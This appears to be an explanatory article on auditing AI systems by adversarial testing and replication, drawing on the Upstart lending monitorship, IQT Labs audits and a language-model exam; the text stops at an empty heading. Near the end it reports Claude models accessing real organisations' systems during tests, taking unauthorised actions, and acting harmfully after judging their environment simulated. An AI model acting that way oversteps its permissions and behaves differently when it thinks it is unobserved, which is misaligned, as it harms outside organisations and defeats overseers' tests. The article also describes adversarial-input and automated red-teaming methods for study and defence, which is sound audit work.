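# Auditing AI Systems by Adversarial Testing and Independent Replication

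## What are adversarial testing and functionality replication?

Adversarial testing and functionality replication let an outside auditor examine an AI system without relying on the developer's own tests. In adversarial testing, the auditor searches for inputs that produce wrong, unstable or unfair outputs. In functionality replication, the auditor builds or obtains a second model that performs the same task, then studies the cases where the two models' outputs differ. Auditors use both techniques on scoring models, which rate people's creditworthiness or risk of reoffending, and on the language models behind chatbots.

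Upstart, an American lending platform, has undergone a version of both. Its machine-learning model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and banks use the predictions to approve and price personal loans. The model's inputs include the applicant's education, which worried the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group for student debtors. *New report finds educational redlining penalizes borrowers who attended community colleges* (2020) describes the group's "mystery shopping", in which testers entered fictional borrowers into the rate-quote page on Upstart's website, changing the college and keeping income, savings, occupation and loan amount the same. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. The gap was at least $1,724 for a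 graduate of New Mexico State University, where nearly 59% of students are Latino.

Upstart disputed the result, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) sets out both sides. The testers had sent 26 requests over two and a half months, all using one person's credit report. Upstart replied that its model and the credit report had both changed during that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. The advocacy group disagrees about the timing. But even on Upstart's account, about $1,750 of the Howard gap remains, and the college was the only other thing that differed. If the testers had kept resubmitting one unchanged application throughout, they would have measured the effect of those changes directly. Upstart also objected that its model has over 1,500 variables, so no two real applicants would ever match so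 closely. That is a good reason not to read the dollar figures as what typical graduates pay, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the college affected the price.

The second technique was used after December 2020, when Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the advocacy group appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor with access to Upstart's data. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the firm and its technical partners trained many alternative models, each with a different subset of Upstart's input variables or different training settings. One of them, "Model 2", identified future defaulters as well as Upstart's model did and narrowed the gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It did slightly worse on Upstart's own accuracy measure, which also accounts for early repayment.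 The monitor estimated that switching to Model 2 would cut the lenders' and investors' expected profit by about 3.6% if Upstart's existing predictions were exactly right.

That finding bears on whether a lender has to accept the racial gap in approvals to predict default well, and no number of rate quotes could have produced it. It did not settle the matter in practice. Upstart had replaced its model before the monitor finished, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports an impasse over how much accuracy an alternative model may lose and still count as good enough. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but not the one on that question.

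### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. This definition excludes much academic work. Researchers who train a toy model and measure its fairness have no identified target, and a study of safety in the abstract doesn't lead to a judgement about anyone's product. The mystery shopping counts as an audit because it had a named target and an expectation that similar borrowers should pay similar prices.

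Other definitions of "audit" would exclude it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies building the most capable AI systems, reserves the word for work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures a system's properties and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true; an audit includes both. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces some of the confusion to the word's several origins. Financial auditors check a company's records and mostly provide reassurance. Social scientists have used "audit study" since the 1950s for a field experiment that looks for discrimination. In a well-known example, researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. The test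 of Upstart's rate quotes is an audit in this second sense.

A developer's own evaluation may use the same methods as an audit. Upstart, for instance, had used functionality replication in a 2017 application to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator. It compared its model with a hypothetical one that it had designed to imitate traditional credit scoring. For a sample of people with Upstart loans, the average interest rate was 16.7% under Upstart's model and 23.4% under the imitation. The regulator later published further results of this kind from Upstart and, as Relman Colfax notes, did not replicate them. The figures may well be right, but Upstart built the comparison model that made its own look good, and it chose the sample. People who took an Upstart loan are more likely than others to have been offered a good rate by Upstart.

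A benchmark score is even further from an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or cases that developers use to compare models. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives two reasons why a good score proves little. Deployed systems usually combine several models with data pipelines and human users, so a fault can arise in parts the benchmark didn't test. Developers can also engineer a product to do well on a known test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. A score also doesn't include a standard for acceptable performance, and 90 per cent accuracy could be excellent for sorting photographs but unacceptable for refusing loans.

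### Two senses of independence

People usually call an audit independent when the auditor is free of the developer, but they disagree about how free the auditor must be. Birhane and colleagues ask only that the assessors be operationally separate from the engineers, so a different department of the same company can qualify. They call anyone with a contract with the developer an internal auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired outsider an external auditor and keep "third-party" for those whom the developer did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. An accounting firm hired by the developer would therefore be internal by Birhane and colleagues' definition and external by Cen and Alur's. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on money and careers. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want cooling-off periods for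 people who move between auditing and industry.

Functionality replication adds a separate requirement that the reference model be independent. A reference model is any model used as the control in a comparison with the audited system, and it is independent to the extent that it does not share that system's data, code and errors. An auditor with no ties to the developer can still use a reference model that is closely related to the audited system.

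That is roughly what happened with Upstart. Parties on both sides of the dispute chose the monitor, Relman Colfax, but its alternative models drew on Upstart's variables and were trained on Upstart's loans, all of which had gone to people Upstart approved. If an earlier version of the model had wrongly rejected some class of good borrowers, there were no repayment records for them, so neither the current model nor any alternative could learn that they would have paid. Relman Colfax pointed out this limit itself. It also checked predictions against what borrowers from 2017 and early 2018 had done, and found that Upstart's model and the two leading alternatives all overpredicted default. Comparing the three models with one another might have missed this fault because they shared it. A false agreement occurs when two models give the same wrong answer, so comparing them flags nothing.

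Conversely, an audit could have an independent reference model but no independent auditor. For example, a developer's own staff could check their model against a rival company's model built from different data.

### The official case for outside evaluation

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued that developers' self-assessments are valuable but unlikely to be enough. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a longer report, the agency acknowledged that internal evaluation was the more mature practice and benefited from access to the relevant material. But it said organisations would probably judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. One respondent to its consultation called self-certification of software "a clear conflict of interest". Companies also tend to keep internal evaluations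 private, and the agency accepted that requiring companies to publish them might make them less thorough. It also cited public trust and the experience of other fields, where independent checks on management have proved necessary.

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes audits as the middle step in a process where disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation informs consequences such as liability and regulation. According to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024), NTIA recommended that government require independent audits of high-risk systems that directly affect rights and safety, with the meaning of "high risk" varying by sector.

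NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) relayed complaints that too few people have the necessary mix of technical and social expertise, and that evaluators lack data, computing power and money. Standards were also incomplete. Without an agreed standard, an auditor has to weigh many factors and can reach almost any verdict, so NTIA wanted auditors to disclose their scope and methods. Respondents also feared capture, since a company that picks its own auditor has little reason to pick a strict one. Access remains a problem. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products.

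Some critics rejected the whole approach. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argued that mandatory audits would divert money from hiring engineers to hiring auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster. The Upstart case partly supports her argument, because the monitorship was voluntary and the company changed many of its procedures. But the monitorship was a response to outside testing and letters from senators, and it stopped where the company disagreed.

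### Access, robustness and group bias

An outsider's options depend first on access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, but not the model's internals. The mystery shoppers had a limited form of it. Cen and Alur regard it as the minimum for any meaningful audit, partly because evidence from a system's own answers is definitely about that system, and partly because the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. It also lets an auditor try hypothetical cases before the system is deployed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall and Chan, 2024) describes two fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal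 tests.

In Upstart's case, rate quotes showed that an applicant's college affected the price, but not how. Upstart explained in its answers to the senators that it had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, primarily by their students' average entrance-test scores. Over 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half.

Robustness means that a system's output stays the same under changes that should not matter. For example, a credit score should not change because an applicant writes "St." instead of "Street". Deciding which changes should not matter is often the hard part. The advocacy group thought that otherwise identical borrowers should get the same result whichever college they chose, while Upstart regarded education as legitimate evidence about repayment, so they could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about whether the system had failed.

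For group bias there are two broad families of measure. One compares approval rates. The monitor used the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Relman Colfax treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to call for a search for fairer alternatives. That threshold is stricter than the 0.80 customary in American employment law. The other family of measures compares error rates, such as how often the model marks people who would have repaid as likely defaulters.

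The two measures can give conflicting results. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. Its error rate would be zero for both groups, but the adverse impact ratio would be 60 ÷ 80, again 0.75. Calculating error rates also requires knowing what happened afterwards, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

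The choice of measure matters even among those that use outcomes. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had rated high-risk. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each racial group.

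### Other names for replication, and how it joins with adversarial testing

"Functionality replication" is not a fixed term, and the practice has several other names. Banks call it benchmarking (unrelated to benchmark scores) and call the second model a challenger model. Machine-learning researchers use the term surrogate model, usually for a copy trained to reproduce another model's outputs. In software engineering, differential testing means running the same inputs through several programs that do the same job and examining the cases where their outputs differ. Software engineers also use reference implementations, which are programs that define correct behaviour. A reference model in an audit does not define correct behaviour, so when it disagrees with the audited system, either or both may be wrong.

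A discrepancy is still useful, because an auditor with only a list of difficult inputs often cannot tell a good output from a bad one. The mystery shoppers avoided this problem by comparing pairs. They did not need to know the right price for a Howard graduate, only whether it differed from the price for a matching graduate elsewhere. But pairs cover only a limited set of cases. Suppose a self-employed applicant with two degrees and no credit history receives a quote of 14%. Nobody can look up the correct rate. If a reference model with a sound record gives the same applicant 9%, the auditor has a reason to investigate that case before thousands of others.

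Replication, by contrast, needs unusual cases. Two competent models will tend to agree about ordinary applicants, who make up most of the data behind both, so comparing them on those applicants may reveal little. Relman Colfax compared approval rates on 100,000 randomly chosen applicants. That is the right sample for measuring a gap between large groups, but an unusual kind of applicant might appear in it only a few times or never. To find out how the models treat such applicants, an auditor has to seek them out and run their applications through both models.

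## How do auditors find inputs on which a system fails?

Auditors find failing inputs in five main ways: asking experts to write difficult cases, varying real cases systematically, running an automated search that uses the system's outputs, following the model's gradients, or having a language model write the tests. The choice depends partly on access, since gradient search requires the model's weights while expert cases require almost no knowledge of the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers, civil-society groups and users typically have only black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors tend to get "grey-box" access, which adds some documentation and controlled testing, and internal teams usually have full access.

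### Deciding where to look

Auditors cannot try every input, so they start by guessing which failures matter. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) borrow failure modes and effects analysis from safety engineering. Auditors list the ways a product could fail, rate each by likelihood and severity, and give priority to the likely and dangerous ones. One of the paper's invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when its software detects a smile. Most failures would only annoy a customer, although the booth might regularly exclude autistic people and others who smile differently. The other example is a tool that screens for child abuse, where a missed case could end in a death and a false alarm could separate a family. The screening tool would deserve far more testing even if both products had the same error rate.

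Raji and colleagues also distinguish tailored inputs from imperceptible changes. A tailored input is a realistic case aimed at a suspected weakness, such as an applicant who belongs to two disadvantaged groups. An imperceptible change alters an image's pixels too slightly for a person to see, but enough to make the model misidentify the image. The two approaches can complement each other, but tailored inputs are usually the better start for an audit of bias or everyday reliability, because real users will send similar ones.

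Some evidence for that order comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. With the law firm BNH.AI, IQT Labs collected 169 failures of AI tools reported in the news between 1988 and 2021. Brennen and Ashley report in *AI Assurance* that 95% were unintentional. Attacks may account for more than 5% of all failures, since successful attackers have reasons to keep quiet.

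To rank failures, Raji and colleagues estimate each one's likelihood partly from how often it occurs during adversarial testing, but the number of failures found in a search does not measure how often the system fails in use. They also wrote for a company's own auditors, who can interview the engineers. Outside auditors have to build the list of possible failures from complaints, published documents and past incidents. For its audit of a language model, IQT Labs (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such incidents.

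### Cases written by experts

An expert who writes test cases needs to understand the work the system does and have a way to submit the cases. The first of three audits by IQT Labs shows what a very small team can find this way. Between July and September 2021, Andrea Brennen, a designer, and Ryan Ashley, a security specialist, audited FakeFinder, a tool that predicts whether a video is a deepfake. Fischer recounts in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that they kept the audit small on purpose and took legal advice from the two founders of BNH.AI. The audit was internal because colleagues at IQT Labs had built the tool, but its six detection models came from elsewhere, and five of them had placed at the top of a public contest held by Facebook (now Meta).

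The auditors examined FakeFinder's ethics, user experience, bias and security, and asked in each case whether users were getting what they expected. They made their most useful finding by comparing the tool's description with the contest's training data. They concluded that every fake in that data was probably a "face swap", which puts one person's face on another person's body. Facebook hadn't told the contestants, and users couldn't have learned this from FakeFinder's documentation or interface. An intelligence analyst could therefore have taken a "not fake" result to mean that a video was authentic when someone had manipulated it in another way.

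It is less certain how badly FakeFinder does on other fakes. Brennen and Ashley wrote in their original account that they couldn't say which kinds the tool would catch. Two years later, Brennen stated flatly in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that many models trained on the contest data "failed to find other kinds of deepfakes". Testing FakeFinder on a set of expert-made videos, each using a different technique, would measure its performance on other fakes directly.

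For the bias tests, the auditors labelled a small set of the contest's videos by the race and gender they perceived, and BNH.AI ran the tests on two of the six detectors. In a later post, Brennen and Ashley report that one detector, NTech, wrongly flagged genuine videos of East Asian faces at 6.44 times the rate for white faces. At that ratio, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine videos of white people would wrongly flag about 3.2% of those of East Asian people. The sample was small, and the labels may not match how the people in the videos would describe themselves, so the finding that the rate was higher for East Asian faces is more reliable than the exact multiple.

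BNH.AI also calculated adverse impact ratios from how often the detectors called each group's faces fake, and checked whether any fell below the customary threshold of 0.8. Both detectors scored below it for South Asian faces, which the auditors attributed to too few examples. But a minimum ratio treats being called fake as a benefit. A detector can easily pass this test while wrongly calling one group's faces fake six times as often as another's, so the auditors were right to compare error rates as well.

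The bias tests also showed why an auditor needs inputs that the developer didn't train on. NTech's scores for correctly identified fakes showed no worrying differences between groups on its training videos, but on separate test videos they differed by 10.67% between white and Black faces and by 11.08% between men and women. The other detector, Selimsef, lost accuracy sharply on the test videos, but it did so across all groups. The security review found faults outside the models, including one in the programming interface that would have let a stranger take over the whole system.

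IQT Labs' audit of SkyScan depended even more on specialist knowledge. SkyScan, which IQT Labs also built, photographs aircraft and labels the pictures using the radio signals that aircraft broadcast, so that the labelled pictures can train other models. In *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, Ashley, Brennen and colleagues describe ten attacks, including falsifying location and aircraft signals, corrupting the training data and evading the model trained on it. They found that hardware made the audit harder because it gave attackers more ways to interfere with the system. According to Brennen, the signal attacks were possible only because one member of the team knew hardware well. A false signal can put a wrong label on an ordinary photograph, so a tester who varied only the photographs would miss this failure.

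Expert-written cases are expensive and reflect what the experts expect. Brennen recommends mixed teams that start by assuming the tool has serious faults, because data scientists who think alike may play down problems. Experts may also misjudge which cases are hard for a machine, as shown by a much larger test of language models described below.

### Systematic variation of real cases

In systematic variation, an auditor takes real cases and changes one feature at a time, as the mystery shoppers did with Upstart applicants' colleges. The auditor needs real cases and a reason to think that the change shouldn't affect the result. This method can test far more inputs than writing cases by hand, and any difference in the output is easy to explain.

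IQT Labs used it in 2022 on RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. The team had grown to include data scientists, a quality-assurance engineer and a data-visualisation expert. *Is your AI a "Clever Hans"?* (McGregor, Brennen and Hostetler) reports that the work took eight people several months. RoBERTa is a component for other software and has no single purpose, so the auditors had to imagine a use before they could assess the harm a failure could cause. They imagined an analyst using it to list everyone named in a set of documents. For that use, the model would be biased if it reliably found English names but missed others.

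In *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph tested a version of RoBERTa trained on text in about 100 languages. They took 13 classic novels in which the characters' names were already marked, and replaced the names at random with names from another language. They then divided the model's recall, the share of names it found, by its recall for English names. They counted a language as showing bias only if this ratio differed from 1 by more than 20%. Names from widely spoken languages all passed.

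The auditors had expected to find bias, so they went on to rarer languages. The model finally failed on names in Saisiyat, a language spoken by a small community in Taiwan and absent from the training data. The auditors suspected that unusual groups of letters and symbols in the names caused the failure. To check, they attached one such group to names from other languages, and recall fell for all of them. When they attached "son", a common ending in English surnames, recall rose. This is good evidence that the model relies on a name's spelling as well as the sentence around it. However, the unusual group consisted entirely of punctuation-like symbols, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of a rare language from that of odd punctuation.

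The 20% threshold also affects the verdict. If the model found 90 of 100 English names, it could find only 75 of 100 names from another language and still pass. Calix and Ben-Joseph wanted a strict criterion because other researchers had treated tiny differences as bias. But an analyst looking for a particular person might care a great deal about those 15 extra misses.

The auditors also had RoBERTa complete sentences in which a named person is carefully holding something, and a separate model rated how positive each finished sentence sounded. Sentences with the altered names were rated negative for almost every language. Because the rating model also received the names, the negative ratings may have come from that model rather than from RoBERTa's completions, but IQT Labs listed a tendency to "assign negative sentiment to rare names" among its main concerns about RoBERTa. The auditors could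 have separated the two models' effects by putting the same ordinary name into every finished sentence before rating it.

Varying the inputs reveals only failures tied to the features the auditor thought to vary. Fischer notes that the team tried over a dozen languages before it found the weakness, and that the world has more than 7,000. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues point out in *AI Evaluation Authorities* that auditors typically run such tests once and discard them, but the tests can be reused. Chadda's team turned an earlier audit of name-finding systems into a standing test for similar products.

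### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that combines expert-written cases with systematic variation. They gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people can answer. Some ask the model to count the objects in a picture or sort a list. The Google team were outside testers for the eleven models that belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic. They tested the models without the instructions, search tools and code tools that surround them in many products.

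The researchers wrote seed questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each seed, changing names, word order or layout but not the underlying task, and again kept only those that made some model fail. Four people tried each seed question without help, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three solved. After removing ambiguous questions, they had 136 families, each with one seed and three variants.

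Each model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of single tries that were right. A stricter score is the chance that four tries, drawn from the six, are all right:

chance of four right answers = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of right answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A model that is right all six times scores 1. With one mistake it scores 5 ÷ 15, or a third, and with two it scores 1 ÷ 15. The strictest score multiplies these figures across a family's four questions to give the chance that all 16 answers are right. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

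| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
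| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 6.6 percentage points apart on a single try and 29.4 apart on the strictest score. The gap widens partly because small error rates add up over 16 tries. Part of Opus's shortfall comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Without the refusals, its strictest score would be 67.4%.

Auditors learn different things from repeating a question and from asking close variants of it. Repeating a question hardly changed Astra's score, because the model usually answered correctly every time or missed every time. Nearly all of the drop in its score came from requiring it to get the variants right as well. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always missed and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

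A model's success on one question in a family was a poor predictor of its success on the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. A model that simply lacked a skill should have failed several. Models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while the other three caused few errors.

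In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. Misreading images accounted for 73% of errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strictest score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. An audit of a product should therefore use the same effort setting as the product.

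People did worst on logic and best on images, while the models did the reverse. An expert who writes only questions that feel difficult will therefore tend to miss the models' weaknesses.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already gotten wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection didn't target them individually, but they may share the weaknesses it targeted in earlier models. There is also no human score on the strictest measure. A single person got 90.8% of the final seed questions right. If human mistakes were independent, that person would answer all four questions in a family correctly about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), even with one try at each.

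### Search that uses only outputs

An auditor can automate the search by letting each output guide the next input. The program starts from a real case, makes a small change and checks whether the output has moved towards failure. If it has, the program keeps the change and tries another. Kelly and colleagues used a simple form of this in which people wrote the questions and the researchers kept only those that some model had missed.

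The method needs a score for how close an output is to failure, and many queries. Suppose a lender's system takes 1,500 inputs and returns a price. To find which small change raises the price most, the program must submit the original case and one altered copy for each input, which takes 1,501 queries for a single step. The mystery shoppers who tested Upstart sent only 26. Outsiders also can't change most of the inputs, because those inputs come from a credit report, not the application form.

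Some systems return only a decision, such as "approve" or "refuse", so most small changes to an input have no visible effect. The program can instead start with one approved and one refused application and test the point halfway between them. If that point is approved, the boundary lies between it and the refused application. Each query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. If the two applications differ only in something that shouldn't matter, the program has found a bias and roughly where it starts.

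Automated search can find combinations of input values that no expert would have thought of. But it can get stuck when a failure requires two changes at once, because either change alone may look harmless. It will also produce impossible cases, such as an applicant aged 25 with 20 years in the same job, unless the auditor rules them out.

### Search that uses the model's gradients

With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes will have the most effect without trying them one by one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each input, showing how much the model's error would grow if that input rose slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's weights. An auditor keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. A basic gradient step is:

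new input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to x)

Here x is the original input and ε is the largest change allowed to any one part of it. The sign is +1 or −1, so each pixel of an image becomes slightly lighter or darker, whichever increases the error.

A simplified deepfake detector shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the image is fake. A genuine image has a total of −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. The auditor raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowers every other pixel by the same amount. A person would hardly notice, but each change increases the total, which rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 to reach +1. The detector then gives a 73% probability that the genuine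 image is fake. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, so auditors usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

Gradient search is good at finding small changes to an input that change the output. It works less well on text because there is nothing halfway between two words. The program has to use the gradient to suggest replacement words and then test them, and the result is often gibberish. In a credit model, the search may alter facts that no applicant could change. An auditor therefore has to limit the search to plausible inputs, or accept that the result shows what an attacker could do and not what customers will experience. Attackers may not use gradient search at all. Brennen notes that they often take the easiest way in, which may be the software around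 the model.

An auditor without white-box access can sometimes run the search on a mimic model, a copy trained to reproduce the audited system's outputs, and then check each resulting input on the real system. Failures often carry over, but not always. Gradient search can also look for inputs on which models disagree, as in DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool for neural networks.

### Language models that write and refine tests

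A language model can write tests for another system using only black-box access to it. The auditor describes the failure to look for, and the writing model produces a batch of inputs. The audited system responds, a judge (often another language model) marks the responses, and the writing model uses the marks to produce the next batch. This method suits chatbots especially well, because the writing model can keep up a long conversation and change its approach when an answer is evasive.

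A language model can write fluent, realistic test cases far faster than people can. But it may repeat one successful idea in different words, so a thousand failing inputs may all come from a single fault. It may also miss the same things as the audited system, particularly if one company made both. Auditors can reduce these problems by grouping similar failures and by using models from several companies to write the tests.

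The judge can also mark answers incorrectly. Kelly and colleagues used one Gemini model to mark the answers in Humanity's First Exam, then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures. Claude flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly right. When Claude and a second Gemini model sorted the failures by cause, they agreed on 84% of them. The exam questions mostly had short, definite answers. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot's advice is harmful or discriminatory, so people should read at least a sample of the advice.

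### A legal duty to test

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must by law carry out adversarial testing. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article doesn't cover specialised credit models like Upstart's. Developers must evaluate the covered models with up-to-date, standardised methods, and must conduct and document adversarial tests aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks. The article doesn't prescribe a search method or require an outside auditor, although the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing as an option.

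### Harm to outsiders during tests

Tests can harm people who have no part in them. A made-up report to a live child-abuse hotline, for example, could take a caseworker away from a real one. The risk is greater when the audited system can act on its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had made contact with two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

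By September 2026 Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The company had first described the problem as mainly operational, but it now also attributed it to the models disregarding evidence that the systems were real. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside partners who run cybersecurity tests on its models to block internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because a model that can't solve it as intended may try another way. The instructions should state which systems are in scope and tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it there is no internet.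 A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

Some tests need real internet access. In a separate incident, a Claude model took unauthorised actions while using internet access that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it. Simulating the outside world is safer, but Anthropic is cautious about how well such results apply to real systems. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

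## How can an output be judged without an answer key?

When an auditor makes up a loan applicant or alters a photograph of a road, there is usually no record of what the system should do. Software engineers call any means of deciding whether an output is right a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. As early as 1981, the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker discussed "non-testable" programs, which nobody would need to write if the correct answer were known. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) applies the same description to learned models. A bank, for example, uses a model to predict default because it doesn't know which borrowers will default.

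Without an answer key, an auditor can check whether two outputs are related as they should be, ask people to judge the output, or compare the system with others that do the same job.

### Relations between outputs

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1.2, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so the program should return the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If the two values differ, the tester has found an error without looking up either answer.

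An auditor can test robustness by slightly darkening a photograph, or mirroring it, and checking whether the output stays the same. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) describes a publicly distributed image classifier that correctly labelled a picture as a white shark but labelled its mirror image as a washbasin. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving software, found more than 1,000 errors by altering driving images in nine ways, including rain, fog and blur, and checking whether the steering angle stayed roughly the same.

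The auditor can test for bias by submitting two loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. The mystery shoppers did the same with colleges. Themis, a tool that automates such comparisons, found discrimination by gender, marital status or race affecting as many as 77.2% of the people in the datasets tested, according to Zhang, Harman and colleagues.

A relation can also require outputs to differ in a predictable way. Adding a car to a picture should increase the number of objects a detector counts, and mirroring an image of a road should reverse the predicted steering angle. For language models, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect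 the contradiction without doing any arithmetic.

The auditor has to choose relations that hold for the task. A photograph of a shark still shows a shark after half a turn, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) separates properties that a correct program must have from properties that its users merely expect. The sine rule follows from mathematics, so any violation is a fault. The rule that a borrower's college shouldn't affect the price is an expectation, and Upstart rejected it. Many relations also need a tolerance, because a change of a tenth of a degree in a steering angle is too small to matter.

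Passing such a test proves little about whether a model is right. A classifier that labels every picture "washbasin" will pass a test that darkens the pictures, because its answer never changes. A model that labels "61 is larger than 72" true and "61 is smaller than 72" false is consistent but wrong. Zhang, Harman and colleagues describe an experiment in which metamorphic relations caught 71% of the bugs planted in image classifiers. Ahuja and colleagues consider that rate far too low for safety-critical uses. They also point out that when a relation fails, both outputs may be wrong.

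### Human judgement

People can often judge an output directly, which is quick and reliable for a picture of a shark. But even a security professional may struggle to tell whether a program is malicious without running it in a sealed environment, which takes time. Seca notes that companies often pay outside firms to label data, and that this can be expensive.

Experts also disagree with one another. For *ArabiGEE* (2026), a project on explaining grammatical errors in Arabic, two annotators classified the errors in 1,000 pairs of words. They gave exactly the same classification for 78.7% of the pairs and settled the other 213 together. If the project had relied on one annotator, about a fifth of its answer key would have depended on which one it chose. Some disagreements arise because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Seca asks how to label a picture of a bucket of oranges,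 and either "bucket" or "oranges" seems fair.

Some outputs cannot be checked by anyone when the system produces them. A loan officer can say whether a predicted default risk of 12% looks reasonable for an invented applicant, but that opinion is also a prediction.

### From compilers to learned models

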